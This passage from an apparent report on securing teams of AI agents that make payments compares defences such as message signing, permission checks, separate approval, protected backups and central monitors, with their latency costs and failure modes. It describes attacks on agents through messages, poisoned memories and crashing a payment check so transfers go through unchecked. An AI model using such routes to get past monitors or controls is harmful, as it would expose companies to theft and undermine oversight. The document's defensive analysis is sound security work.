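| TRACE | Outdated memories | Saved memories and later changes | Withholds memories when an agent returns | Intact checkpoints and source records | Removes revoked memories from use |
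| Protected backups | Lasting damage | Earlier clean state | Restores files and memories | Backups beyond the agents' reach | Restores data, but not money already sent |

Signing and SecMAS mainly address attacks that arrive in messages. Permission checks, separate approval and protected backups work against attacks through both messages and the environment because they don't depend on what led the agent to request an action.

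### What the controls cost

Signing adds little delay. In Paul and Nandy's system, signing and checking 15 messages added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds. Ge's four layers of protection added a median of about 980 milliseconds per tool call, all but 18 of them from the judge model. One extra second hardly matters for a bank transfer, but 50 such calls in a row would add about 49 seconds to a task. Waiting for a person can take hours.

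Strict controls can also stop useful work, as the loss of cooperation in the laboratory showed. An executor that rejected every new account would be safe from this theft but couldn't pay new suppliers. Matsuoka warns that people will disable a control that blocks most legitimate work, bypass it, or give it broad exceptions.

Central controls create another risk. A router that enforces every link, or a monitor that reads every message, helps the company see what its team of agents is doing, but it also gives an infrastructure attacker one place from which to read or redirect all the team's messages. Yang and colleagues found relatively little direct evidence about attacks on such components, so the size of this risk is uncertain.

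The company must also decide whether payments stop or continue when a central check fails. If they continue unchecked, an attacker can steal money by crashing the check. Stopping is usually safer for bank transfers, although it lets an attacker delay payments, so the company needs a manual procedure for urgent invoices. It could also put the payment check and the approved list under different administrators, so that an attacker who took over one would not also control the other.
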